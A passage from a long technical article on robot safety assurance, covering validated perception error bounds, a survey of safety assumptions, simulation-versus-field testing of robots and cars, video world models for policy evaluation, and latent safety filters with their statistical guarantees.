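The result is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the robot meets its requirement in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. Suppose engineers used images taken in bright light to estimate TaxiNet's heading accuracy at between 90 and 93 per cent, then found that it was 54 per cent on images taken at night. The confidence, 1 − γ, would fall almost to 0. The safety figure for bright light would still be correct, but anyone could see from the low confidence that it did not apply at night.

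Wider intervals make a new environment more likely to fit, but they weaken the safety figure because the model checker has to assume worse errors. Engineers can choose the balance. Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial waypoint-following task and on the "mountain car", a standard simulation in which a car has to gain momentum between two hills. In their version, a network estimates the car's position from images. The validation step reliably distinguished familiar conditions from altered ones.

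The method requires engineers to collect data in the new environment, including the true positions, before the robot starts work there. It also assumes that the robot's control program and motion are known exactly. Like the TaxiNet tables, it assumes that the environment does not change after the engineers collect the data, so a taxiway that they validated in June may no longer match the data in December.

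### What 104 papers assume

TaxiNet's assumptions about perception are unusually explicit. Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 are on verification, 36 on control and 25 on checking systems while they run. They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees in these papers.

They coded the papers by hand in three rounds. In the first round, they marked every guarantee, its assumptions, and anything the paper said about what happens if an assumption fails. They looked for phrases such as "provided that" as well as the word "assume". In the second, they sorted the assumptions under 14 labels, such as "sensing" or "human behaviour", and revised the labels until they covered every case. In the third, they grouped the labels into four categories. Because one assumption can have several labels, the shares are out of the 637 labels applied, not the 423 assumptions.

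| Category | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | how the model simplifies the system, how accurate it is, properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | surroundings, people, faults, outside tools such as simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | laws of motion, limits of motors and brakes, starting conditions, timing |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | sensors and perception |

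Safety is the most common kind of guarantee, accounting for 27 per cent of the guarantee labels. Perception makes up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind claims about performance or about whether a solution exists, even though a robot cannot avoid an obstacle that it has not detected. Assumptions about sensors are similarly rare. Li and colleagues conclude that many papers take accurate sensing for granted. As a counterexample, they cite a 2021 paper by Yang and Ozay, whose safety guarantee holds only if at most k out of any m successive measurements are missing, a condition that engineers can test.

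Li and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Authors should state whether a guarantee depends on where the system starts, and how sensitive it is to this. The TaxiNet monitor, for instance, needs a known starting position.
- They should state what they require of sensors and perception, such as limits on noise, delay and missed detections, and show how the results change when these get worse.
- They should describe the relevant properties of any neural network, such as how much its output can change when its input changes slightly.
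- They should report two kinds of uncertainty separately: the risk that a run goes wrong, and the risk that the data behind the guarantee were misleading.

The last recommendation leads to a statement of the form

Pr_data[ Pr_run[guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here α limits the risk in a single run, and δ limits the risk of having collected unlucky data. A table like TaxiNet's, used without confidence intervals, gives only the single-run risk.

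The survey's percentages should be read with some caution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that coding by hand is subjective, although they had a sample of 10 to 20 per cent coded twice. They also warn that their broadest label, for how a model simplifies the system, may include assumptions that belong under sensing or perception. That label accounts for 35.5 per cent of the total, so reclassifying even a modest number of assumptions would raise the 8.5 per cent figure considerably. It is also unclear how high that figure should be, since there is little reason to discuss perception in a paper about a controller that uses no camera.

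The sample may not represent the field either. Li and colleagues searched for papers with explicit guarantees, which probably favoured work on modelling and verification over reports on perception or on robots in use. Some authors may have tested their sensors thoroughly but left the tests out of their papers for lack of space.

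## Simulated environments compared with the field

Many of the assumptions Li and colleagues found concern how a model simplifies the system. Researchers can partly measure how much simplification is acceptable by running the same robot software in simulation and in the field.

Making the environment model more permissive is not a complete solution. Formal verification succeeded early with device drivers and with the protocols that keep a computer's memory caches consistent. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* explains that these systems have a well-defined interface with their environment, so engineers can let the environment do anything within a few constraints. For a car in rush-hour traffic, engineers may not even be able to list the variables that matter. If they can, and they let each variable behave freely, the checker is likely to return too many impossible counterexamples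 to be useful. Even for the small rescue drone that Baxter and colleagues studied, most of the first generated tests were impossible.

Adding detail to an environment model removes false alarms but makes the model harder to verify. Farrell and colleagues call the difficulty of carrying an environment model over to the real world the "reality gap", and they warn that narrowing it often makes a model too complex to verify.

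A simulator can include more detail than a model used for formal proofs because it computes one run at a time, but a successful run doesn't prove that the robot will be safe in other runs. If a fault appears in one situation out of a thousand, a thousand randomly chosen tests have a 37 per cent chance of missing it. When a test does fail, engineers can try to repeat that run with a real robot to check the simulator against the field.

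### Thirty-three known bugs

*Can Robot Navigation Bugs be Found in Simulation?* (Sotiropoulos, Guiochet and colleagues, 2017) studies Mana, an outdoor robot at a French research laboratory. Its navigation software estimates the robot's position, maps the ground in three dimensions and plans a path. The planner is an academic version of an algorithm that NASA developed for Mars rovers. It compares a fixed number of arcs in front of the robot, weighing how safe each one is to drive along against how close it leads to the target.

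The team went through fewer than 400 software changes in the developers' own records and found 33 bug fixes. For each bug, the team judged whether it would appear in a simulator with very simple physics, which left out inertia, the forces between wheels and ground, and slippery areas.

| Judgement | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Reproduced in simulation | 11 |
| Reproducible in theory | 21 |
| Not reproducible | 1 |

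The exception involved mechanical vibration while the robot turned on the spot. The other 32 of the 33 bugs did not seem to need a more faithful simulator, but the team reproduced only 11 of them. Of the remaining 21, 11 were ordinary programming errors, mostly memory leaks, which standard software tools can find. Four were in a function that no longer existed, three affected data from a sensor that the simulator lacked, and three required unrealistic planner settings. The developers had not kept all the old versions and configuration files, so the team could not always recreate the faulty software. The team also added inertia to the simulation during the study, which made the physics slightly more complex than at the start.

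The result is plausible because many of the bugs were errors of logic that did not depend on details such as how slippery the grass was. In some cases the robot drove in circles until time ran out, or reached its destination and then reported that it was blocked.

Finding unknown bugs is harder than reproducing known ones. Sotiropoulos and colleagues knew which code was faulty, so they could choose a landscape, a mission and settings that would trigger the fault, even when a bug needed several conditions at once. They also knew what kinds of failure to look for. Their simulator initially detected only collisions, and none of the 13 kinds of failure on their list is simply a collision, so a tester who did not know about a bug could have triggered it and still recorded a pass.

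The sample also contains only bugs that the developers had found and fixed. Any fault that appeared only on wet ground and was never diagnosed would not be among the 33.

### Looking for unknown bugs

The same laboratory then tested Oz, a commercial farm robot, in generated crop fields and compared the results with industrial field tests. In *Testing an agriculture robot in virtual crop fields* (2019), Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues point out that it is difficult to decide whether an autonomous robot has passed a test, because there is no ground truth about which decisions it should take.

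Despite the simple physics, Waeselynck and colleagues found most of the software problems seen in the field, including the one that caused most of the failures. They also found a problem that the field tests had missed, which the manufacturer confirmed, according to LAAS-CNRS's *Software testing of stand-alone systems*. But the simulation could also produce failures that would not happen in a real field. Their study is better evidence for simulation than the Mana study, because the simulated tests had to reveal the problems without anyone setting them up in advance. However, a field with rows of crops is much more orderly than a city street.

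The same test can also pass once and fail the next time. *Testing a non-deterministic robot in simulation* attributes this to the robot's control software and the simulator, neither of which runs exactly the same way twice. If a fault makes a robot fail in 30 per cent of runs, a single run misses it 70 per cent of the time, while ten runs miss it only 3 per cent. But a tester who repeats every test ten times can try only a tenth as many different fields.

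*RoboBugBench* (2026) is a set of 33 robot software bugs for testing automatic repair programs. It grades repairs only in simulation, and about 40 per cent of its verdicts can change when the same test is run again. Its automatic check also accepts some fake repairs that its developers designed to pass it. The developers justify using simulation partly by the finding that simple simulations can reveal most navigation bugs, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured whether the benchmark's verdicts hold for real robots.

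### From the simulator to the test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues compared simulation and reality one test at a time. Their car ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. For the simulation, they built a detailed digital copy of part of a test site in Concord, California, and ran the same software in it.

In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. Three quantities vary: how long the pedestrian waits before starting (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 metres), and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). The safety requirement is

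□(distance > 2.5 m),

measured between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre.

The method is "formal" in that the team wrote the scenario and the requirement in precise languages that software can process. It does not prove anything about the car. The software drew 1,294 combinations of the three quantities at random and simulated each one, and about 2 per cent violated the requirement. This figure also depends on an environment model, because the team made every value within each range equally likely. Real pedestrians might hesitate for three seconds more or less often than the simulated ones.

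The team selected seven cases to test on the track. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but lay close to cases that failed, and two had passed and were surrounded by other passes. On the track, a motorized platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Setting this up took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day.

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
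|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Eight track runs repeated cases that had failed in simulation. Five of them (62.5 per cent) were also unsafe on the track, and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs that repeated cases that had passed, 14 (93.3 per cent) were safe. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1 per cent of the time, so the simulation was useful for choosing tests. The percentages are rough, however. Eight runs are compatible with a true rate of unsafe runs, among cases that failed in simulation, anywhere from about 25 to 90 per cent.

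In M3, the pedestrian was 5.85 metres away in simulation, further than in S1, but only 1.94 metres away in the first track run. Fremont and colleagues had classed M3 as marginal because similar settings led to failures. A simulated pass is therefore more convincing if slightly different versions of the same test also pass.

### Why the track runs differed

Some of the differences came from the test equipment. The platform could not start the dummy automatically after a set delay, so someone started a countdown when the car moved and then triggered the platform by hand. Errors in satellite positioning could also make the car start from a slightly different place.

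Fremont and colleagues list several further possible causes:

- The simulator may have modelled the car's motion inaccurately. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the real one was driving slightly uphill.
- The simulated laser scanner produced fewer points, and the simulated camera images were artificial.
- Apollo ran on different computers in the simulation and in the car, which could change its timing.

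To separate equipment errors from other errors, the team worked out how the dummy had actually moved in several track runs and reran the simulation with those movements, five times for each run. The simulated and real paths overlapped considerably but differed.

The team also replayed the track data to find out why the car had behaved unsafely. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining four unsafe runs, it kept switching between giving way and going first. Fremont and colleagues report these causes only for the track runs, so some of the agreement with the simulation could be accidental. A case counts as a correct prediction even if the simulated car failed because it planned poorly and the real car failed because it did not detect the pedestrian.

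### What a proof would need from a simulator

Fremont and colleagues used the Skorokhod metric to measure how far a car's real runs deviated from the simulated ones. The metric compares two timed paths at the point where they differ most. The distance is 1 if the paths differ by 1 metre at one point and are otherwise identical, or if they are identical but 1 second apart. If engineers can prove an upper limit on this distance, they can transfer temporal-logic guarantees from the simulator to the real car, with a correspondingly smaller safety margin.

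For the four track runs with accurate position data, the average distance between the real path and its simulations was between 5 and 11. The five simulations of the same run differed from one another by only 1 to 4 on average. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

As a rough calculation, if the car's simulated position can be off by up to 5 metres, the simulated car must stay more than 7.5 metres from the pedestrian to ensure that the real one stays more than 2.5 metres away. None of the seven cases, including the two with the safest surroundings, met that standard.

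Measuring more runs would not solve the whole problem, because even after four thousand runs instead of four, the next run could deviate further than any before it. A proof would have to assume a limit on the deviation, like the error limits that Mitsch and colleagues set for a robot's sensors and brakes.

### Generated video as a test environment

Fremont and colleagues needed hundreds of gigabytes of laser and camera data to copy part of one test site. For a household robot, engineers would also have to model cloth, liquids and people, which physics simulators handle poorly. Since 2025, several research groups have tried replacing the simulator with a world model, a program trained on recorded data to predict what a robot will observe after each action.

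*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Google DeepMind. The researchers further trained the video generator Veo 2 on recordings of robots handling objects, then used it to test policies. The policies here are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a two-armed robot.

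The policy receives images from four cameras and plans its next movements. The video model takes the current images and the planned positions of the arms, and generates the images that the cameras would record. These go back to the policy, and the cycle continues for 8 seconds. A person then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

The team compared eight versions of the policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, based on five tasks such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. They ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots, including later tests with altered scenes. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. A developer could use the video model to choose the better of two policies, but not to find out how often either one fails.

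To measure errors in ranking, Choromanski and colleagues use the mean maximum rank violation. If Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, the measure is

(1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|,

where the maximum covers only those policies j that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to i, and is zero if there are none. Suppose three policies really succeed in 80, 60 and 55 per cent of trials, and the simulator swaps the last two. The largest errors are then 0, 0.05 and 0.05, so the average is about 0.03. Swapping two policies of very different quality would increase the measure much more.

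### Changed scenes and dangerous ones

Predicting what happens in situations unlike those in the robot's training data is a harder test for the video model. The team changed the opening picture with an image editor, adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to move. They then recreated the same scenes with real objects.

For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that soft toys would matter least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object most. The rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation with real success rates was 0.86. This is encouraging, but there were only a few conditions to compare, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. All the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made it hard to tell whether the model could rank the policies in that condition. The videos showed that one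 reason for the failures was that the robot reached for familiar objects instead. For example, when the instruction was to put a pink brush into a bowl, it reached for a banana.

The team also used the system to look for dangerous behaviour that would be risky to provoke on a real robot. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, the robot behaved the same way.

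These examples show that the method can find real hazards, but the team does not report how many generated hazards failed to appear on the real robot or how many real hazards the video model failed to generate. A policy that passes every generated test may still be dangerous in a scene the tests did not include.

### Invented objects and missing contact

The video model sometimes breaks the laws of physics. In one clip, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Choromanski and colleagues also found that the model simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects, although contact is when a robot that handles objects can do the most damage. The team cannot yet generate consistent video from all four cameras for a minute or more, so the tests cannot cover a long household task.

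Predicting low success rates on average does not make the video model an over-approximation, which would have to include every behaviour that can occur in the real environment. The model adds impossible behaviours, such as objects that appear from nowhere, and it may leave out real ones, such as a glass slipping from the gripper. A proof that a robot is safe in every video the model could generate would therefore not establish that it is safe in a kitchen.

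The video model avoids one part of the dilemma in "Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence" because nobody has to list the relevant variables in advance. But without a written list like the inspection drone's, engineers can't read the model's assumptions and have to find its errors by comparing it with reality.

Such comparisons are still rare. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, catalogued 160 benchmarks for robots and world models. Of these, 43 score only prediction quality, such as how realistic a video looks, and four turn predictions into actions and measure whether the task succeeds. Jena and colleagues also found that almost no benchmark measures whether a model can predict what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. A simulator for testing policies needs this ability because each new policy will do things that are not in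 the recordings.

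## Safety guarantees built on learned world models

A learned world model can serve as a test environment, like the generated videos at Google DeepMind, but it can also run inside the robot and help prevent dangerous actions. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy use one in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) to keep a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. Fulton and Platzer's monitors relied on hand-written equations of motion, but nobody has such equations for sweets sliding in a soft bag.

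The agent here is a safety filter, a program that checks each action that another program or a human operator proposes. The filter relies on the world model for all its predictions about the arm, the bag and the sweets, so the world model is the environment model.

### From camera images to an override

The latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues has five parts:

1. An encoder compresses the camera images into a long list of numbers, the latent state z. In one simulated test the list has 544 numbers.
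2. A transition model predicts the next latent state z′ from the current one and an action a.
3. A classifier ℓ gives each latent state a score, which is negative if the images show a failure, such as sweets on the table. For the Skittles, people labelled the training images by hand.
4. A value function V gives a negative number to every state from which failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.
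5. An override rule predicts the state that the proposed action leads to. If V is above a small threshold there (0.3 on the real robot), the action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action it rates as safest.

The fourth part comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, an established method for working out which states lead inevitably to failure. The value function satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] },

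where E is the average over the model's predictions for z′. A state can be no better than its own score, and no better than the best state the robot can reach from it. V appears on both sides, so danger spreads backwards from each failure to the states that lead there.

In a simple example, a bag has four states, and the classifier gives 1 to any state without a spill and −1 to any state with one.

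| State | ℓ | Possible next states | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| bag level | 1 | level, tilted | 1 |
| bag tilted, sweets at rest | 1 | level, sliding | 1 |
| sweets sliding out | 1 | spilled | −1 |
| sweets spilled | −1 | spilled | −1 |

Once the sweets are sliding inside the bag, every action ends in a spill, even though the images show nothing wrong yet. The filter therefore lets the robot tilt the bag but blocks the action that would start the sweets sliding.

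The equation also has a useless solution in which all four states get −1, because "level" is doomed if "tilted" is, and the reverse. Nakamura and colleagues avoid this problem with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }.

This version has only one solution, but it gives less weight to distant failures. With the scores above, a state that leads inevitably to a spill in k steps gets the value 1 − 2γᵏ. If γ is 0.99, the value is positive when the spill is at least 69 steps away, or 4.6 seconds at the robot's 15 decisions per second, so the filter would count the state as safe. A threshold above zero catches some of these states.

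Nobody can solve the equation exactly when each latent state contains hundreds of numbers. A program therefore learns an approximate V by reinforcement learning, trying actions inside the world model, where spills do no damage.

### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to steer round an obstacle, because they could calculate the correct answer for that task. The filter avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting positions where a perfect controller could avoid one. A version that received the car's true position instead of images succeeded from 246.

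In the second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier did not detect a failure until step 28, when they had fallen. The comparison method, SQRL, estimates the risk of failure and blocks actions above a chosen limit.

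| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each row covers 50 runs, so the filter reduced the number of failures from 18 to 10.

The team trained the world model for the Skittles on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which were demonstrations of spills. They then trained a deliberately bad lifting program on demonstrations with a bag that was sealed inside, so it never learned that sweets can fall out. Without the filter, this program spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 3 per cent of the time. A well-trained program performed equally well with and without the filter.

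### What the filter guarantees

If the program had computed V exactly, the filter would guarantee that the robot avoids every failure that is avoidable in the world model, or, as Nakamura and colleagues put it, "in its representation of the world". They do not claim this guarantee for their actual filter, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all contain errors.

Extending the guarantee to a real bag requires assuming that the bag behaves as the world model predicts. Dinh and Holvoet could write their assumptions about the drone as formulas, but this assumption involves a model with millions of learned parameters. The definition of failure also comes from data, through the classifier.

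The team tested how far the assumption holds. The filter still prevented spills when the Skittles bag was green or purple, or when a black cloth covered the table. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old one, but the transition model had not been trained on how they move.

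Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. When the car's world model was trained only on recordings without right turns, the filter classified positions as unsafe if the car could stay safe only by turning right.

### A slippery patch missing from the training data

The opposite error is more dangerous. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery patch where the car moves 1.5 times as fast.

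Some geometry shows why this defeats the filter. Suppose that the car has the speed and steering of the one Nakamura and colleagues used, so it moves at 1 m/s and turns by at most 1.25 radians per second. Its tightest turn then has a radius R of 0.8 metres. If it is heading straight for the centre of a round obstacle with radius r, it can still turn away as long as its distance d from the centre satisfies

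d² ≥ 2Rr + r².

| | Speed | Tightest turn | Last point to turn away (r = 0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1 m/s | 0.8 m | 1.02 m from the centre |
| Slippery patch | 1.5 m/s | 1.2 m | 1.20 m from the centre |

At 1.1 metres, the filter calculates that there is still time and lets the car drive on, although a collision is already unavoidable. The error is in the speed that the world model predicts, so it can occur even if V is computed perfectly.

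In the experiment, the car collided under all three earlier filters that Cao and Bansal tested, including one designed to detect when its world model is unreliable.

### Treating uncertain predictions as unsafe

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) introduced the safety filter UNISafe in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, after finding that a world model can wrongly predict an escape from danger. In their example, the training data contained no recordings of a car inside a certain forbidden area. When they had the model predict a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped from the edge to a safe place, so a filter relying on this prediction rated the drive as safe.

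UNISafe adds a group of predictors that learn the same task from different starting values. They tend to agree where they had plenty of data and disagree where they had little. If u is the amount of disagreement and u_max the largest amount allowed, UNISafe replaces the classifier's score with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(u_max − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. A state now counts as a failure if it looks like one or if the predictors disagree too much. The value equation then steers the robot away from states that lead inevitably to either.

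Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

UNISafe prevented a third of the remaining failures, but it overrode actions five times as often and left more tasks unfinished. How uncertainty is measured also matters. A version that also counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty failed in 18 per cent of runs and ran out of time in 28 per cent.

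On the slippery patch, the predictors all predicted the same wrong position because they had been trained on the same recordings, in which the car always moved at normal speed. Cao and Bansal found no noticeable difference between the uncertainty scores inside and outside the patch.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, describe another way disagreement between predictors can mislead. They studied a widely used type of world model on four simulated movement tasks. When the model predicted many steps ahead from an unfamiliar state, its predictions tended to drift back towards familiar states. The predictors agree about familiar states, so the uncertainty fell even as the predictions moved further from what really happened. The predicted rewards could also be too high. This matters for safety filters because they learn V from such predictions.

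### Comparing predictions with what happens

Cao and Bansal measure the error directly. After each step, their filter compares the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder computes from the new image. It uses the collected errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then uses the lowest V within that radius instead of V at the predicted state. The filter therefore becomes more conservative as the errors grow, though small errors barely change it. On the slippery patch, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

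In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model, for example by giving it outdated images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. The new filter failed somewhat more often but completed more tasks. On a real arm carrying a tomato in a dustpan, the new filter prevented at least twice as many failures as any other filter when the images were outdated. The tests on the real arm replayed recorded movements, so they could not show whether the robot would have stalled.

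Like the monitors in earlier sections, this filter can react only after something unexpected has happened. If the slippery patch in the calculation begins 1.1 metres from the centre of the obstacle, the car can no longer avoid a collision once it enters the patch, so the first large error comes too late for the filter to help. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter is reactive and does not formally guarantee safety.

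The comparison also misses anything the camera cannot show. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. The filter succeeded in all 20 trials when it used both a colour camera and an infrared camera, but failed in 85 per cent of trials with the colour camera alone.

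Ordinary accuracy would have hidden much of this problem. A simple classifier given the colour images was right 87 per cent of the time about whether the wax was overheating, but most of the images showed wax at a safe temperature. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and overheated wax equal weight, the accuracy fell to 63 per cent, not far above guessing.

In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle full of rice. The world model with only a colour camera predicted a spill probability below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. It could recognize spilled rice but could not detect beforehand whether the bottle was full. With a touch sensor, the model made this mistake only once.

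### Statistical guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to bound future ones without requiring a correct model. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) explains how it sets the threshold of a safety filter. The filter gives every proposed action a danger score and blocks the action if its score reaches the threshold.

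Suppose engineers want the filter to accept at most 5 per cent of dangerous actions:

1. They collect 99 dangerous actions that they did not use for training, and compute the score of each.
2. They sort the scores and set the threshold at the fifth lowest.
3. A new dangerous action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The filter accepts it only if it lands in one of the lowest five, so the probability is at most 5 per cent.

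With n recorded dangers and a permitted error rate δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. Since k must be at least 1, an error rate of 5 per cent requires at least 19 recorded dangers, and a rate of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999.

The proof holds for any score, even a random one. A filter with random scores would meet the 5 per cent limit by refusing about 95 per cent of all actions, including safe ones, so the guarantee doesn't measure how useful the filter is. Mootz and colleagues trace part of the problem to the latent state. If the encoder gives nearly the same numbers to a safe situation and a dangerous one, a cautious filter has to refuse both. In their navigation test, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels distinguished such situations best, and the filter using it refused the fewest safe actions.

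The 5 per cent is also an average over all dangers. If one danger in twenty involves a glass door, a filter that misses all of those and catches every other danger still meets the limit. The limit applies to each dangerous action separately. If the filter checks 20 dangerous actions, with an independent 5 per cent chance of error on each, it has a 64 per cent chance of accepting at least one.

Conformal prediction can also bound other errors, so it matters which error a guarantee covers. Seo and colleagues use it to choose u_max from recordings of familiar situations. This limits false alarms, in which UNISafe flags a familiar situation as unfamiliar. It does not limit how many unfamiliar situations UNISafe misses, and the slippery patch was one that it missed. Seo and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only this component, not the whole filter.

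Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the world model's error exceeds the radius. With the settings for their simulated arm, the limit for a run of T steps is

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T,

and it holds with a probability of at least 95 per cent. In a run of 100 steps, the true state could therefore lie outside the radius 47 per cent of the time without violating the theorem. The filter's good results come from the experiments and owe little to this bound.

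### When the robot changes what happens around it

Step 3 of the calculation assumes that the new danger is equally likely to take any place in the order. Statisticians call this exchangeability. The assumption holds if the old and new cases come independently from the same source, but a robot's own behaviour can change the source. Cao and Bansal point out that a safety filter may itself cause such a change, because its recovery movements lead to situations that the calibration recordings don't contain.

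People can have the same effect. Suppose a hospital calibrates a delivery robot's filter with recordings of visitors who keep their distance from the robot. After a few weeks, visitors notice that the robot always stops for them, so they start stepping out right in front of it. If 30 per cent of dangers are now of this new kind, and the filter misses half of those but still only 5 per cent of the others, its overall error rate rises to 18.5 per cent, even though the robot and its threshold have not changed.

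The hospital can recalibrate with new recordings, but the new threshold changes the robot's behaviour, and the visitors may adapt again. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from a workshop programme, lists changes in how people interact with a robot among the things that can invalidate a guarantee after deployment. It recommends that robots keep checking their assumptions while they work and that engineers feed violations back into testing and verification.

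### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want proofs for AI systems that act in the physical world, and not just statistical limits. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, name three components that such a proof needs:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
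- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a proved limit on the probability that it does not.

A latent safety filter has a world model and a classifier that serves as a specification, but it has no verifier, because nothing proves that the learned V is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much assurance they offer. A trained black box like the Skittles model ranks low. Models that experts can read and check rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws rank higher still. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop tools for this approach.

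In the LessWrong post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone can supply the world model. He argues that proofs are about symbols, so for the physical world they can at best guarantee something about a rough approximation over a short time. He adds that many of the most important systems, such as the human body, are too complex to model precisely, and that nobody can measure their current state in enough detail to predict their behavior.

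Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be incomplete. The model can represent uncertainty, for instance by allowing a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The system can also compare predictions with observations while it runs, and switch to a safer mode when the two don't match.

Allowing for more possibilities makes a model safer but the robot less useful. The ground robot, for example, needed 11.6 metres of free space once its engineers allowed for people running at 10 m/s. Switching to a safer mode works only if the disagreement shows up while there is still time to act, and it showed up too late for the car that entered the slippery patch 1.1 metres from the centre of the obstacle. Both replies are therefore more convincing for a machine with few relevant variables and time to stop than for a robot in a kitchen. Experts could write a readable model of the bag of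 sweets, but it would have to include the bag's stiffness and the friction inside it, which the robot cannot measure before it starts to lift.
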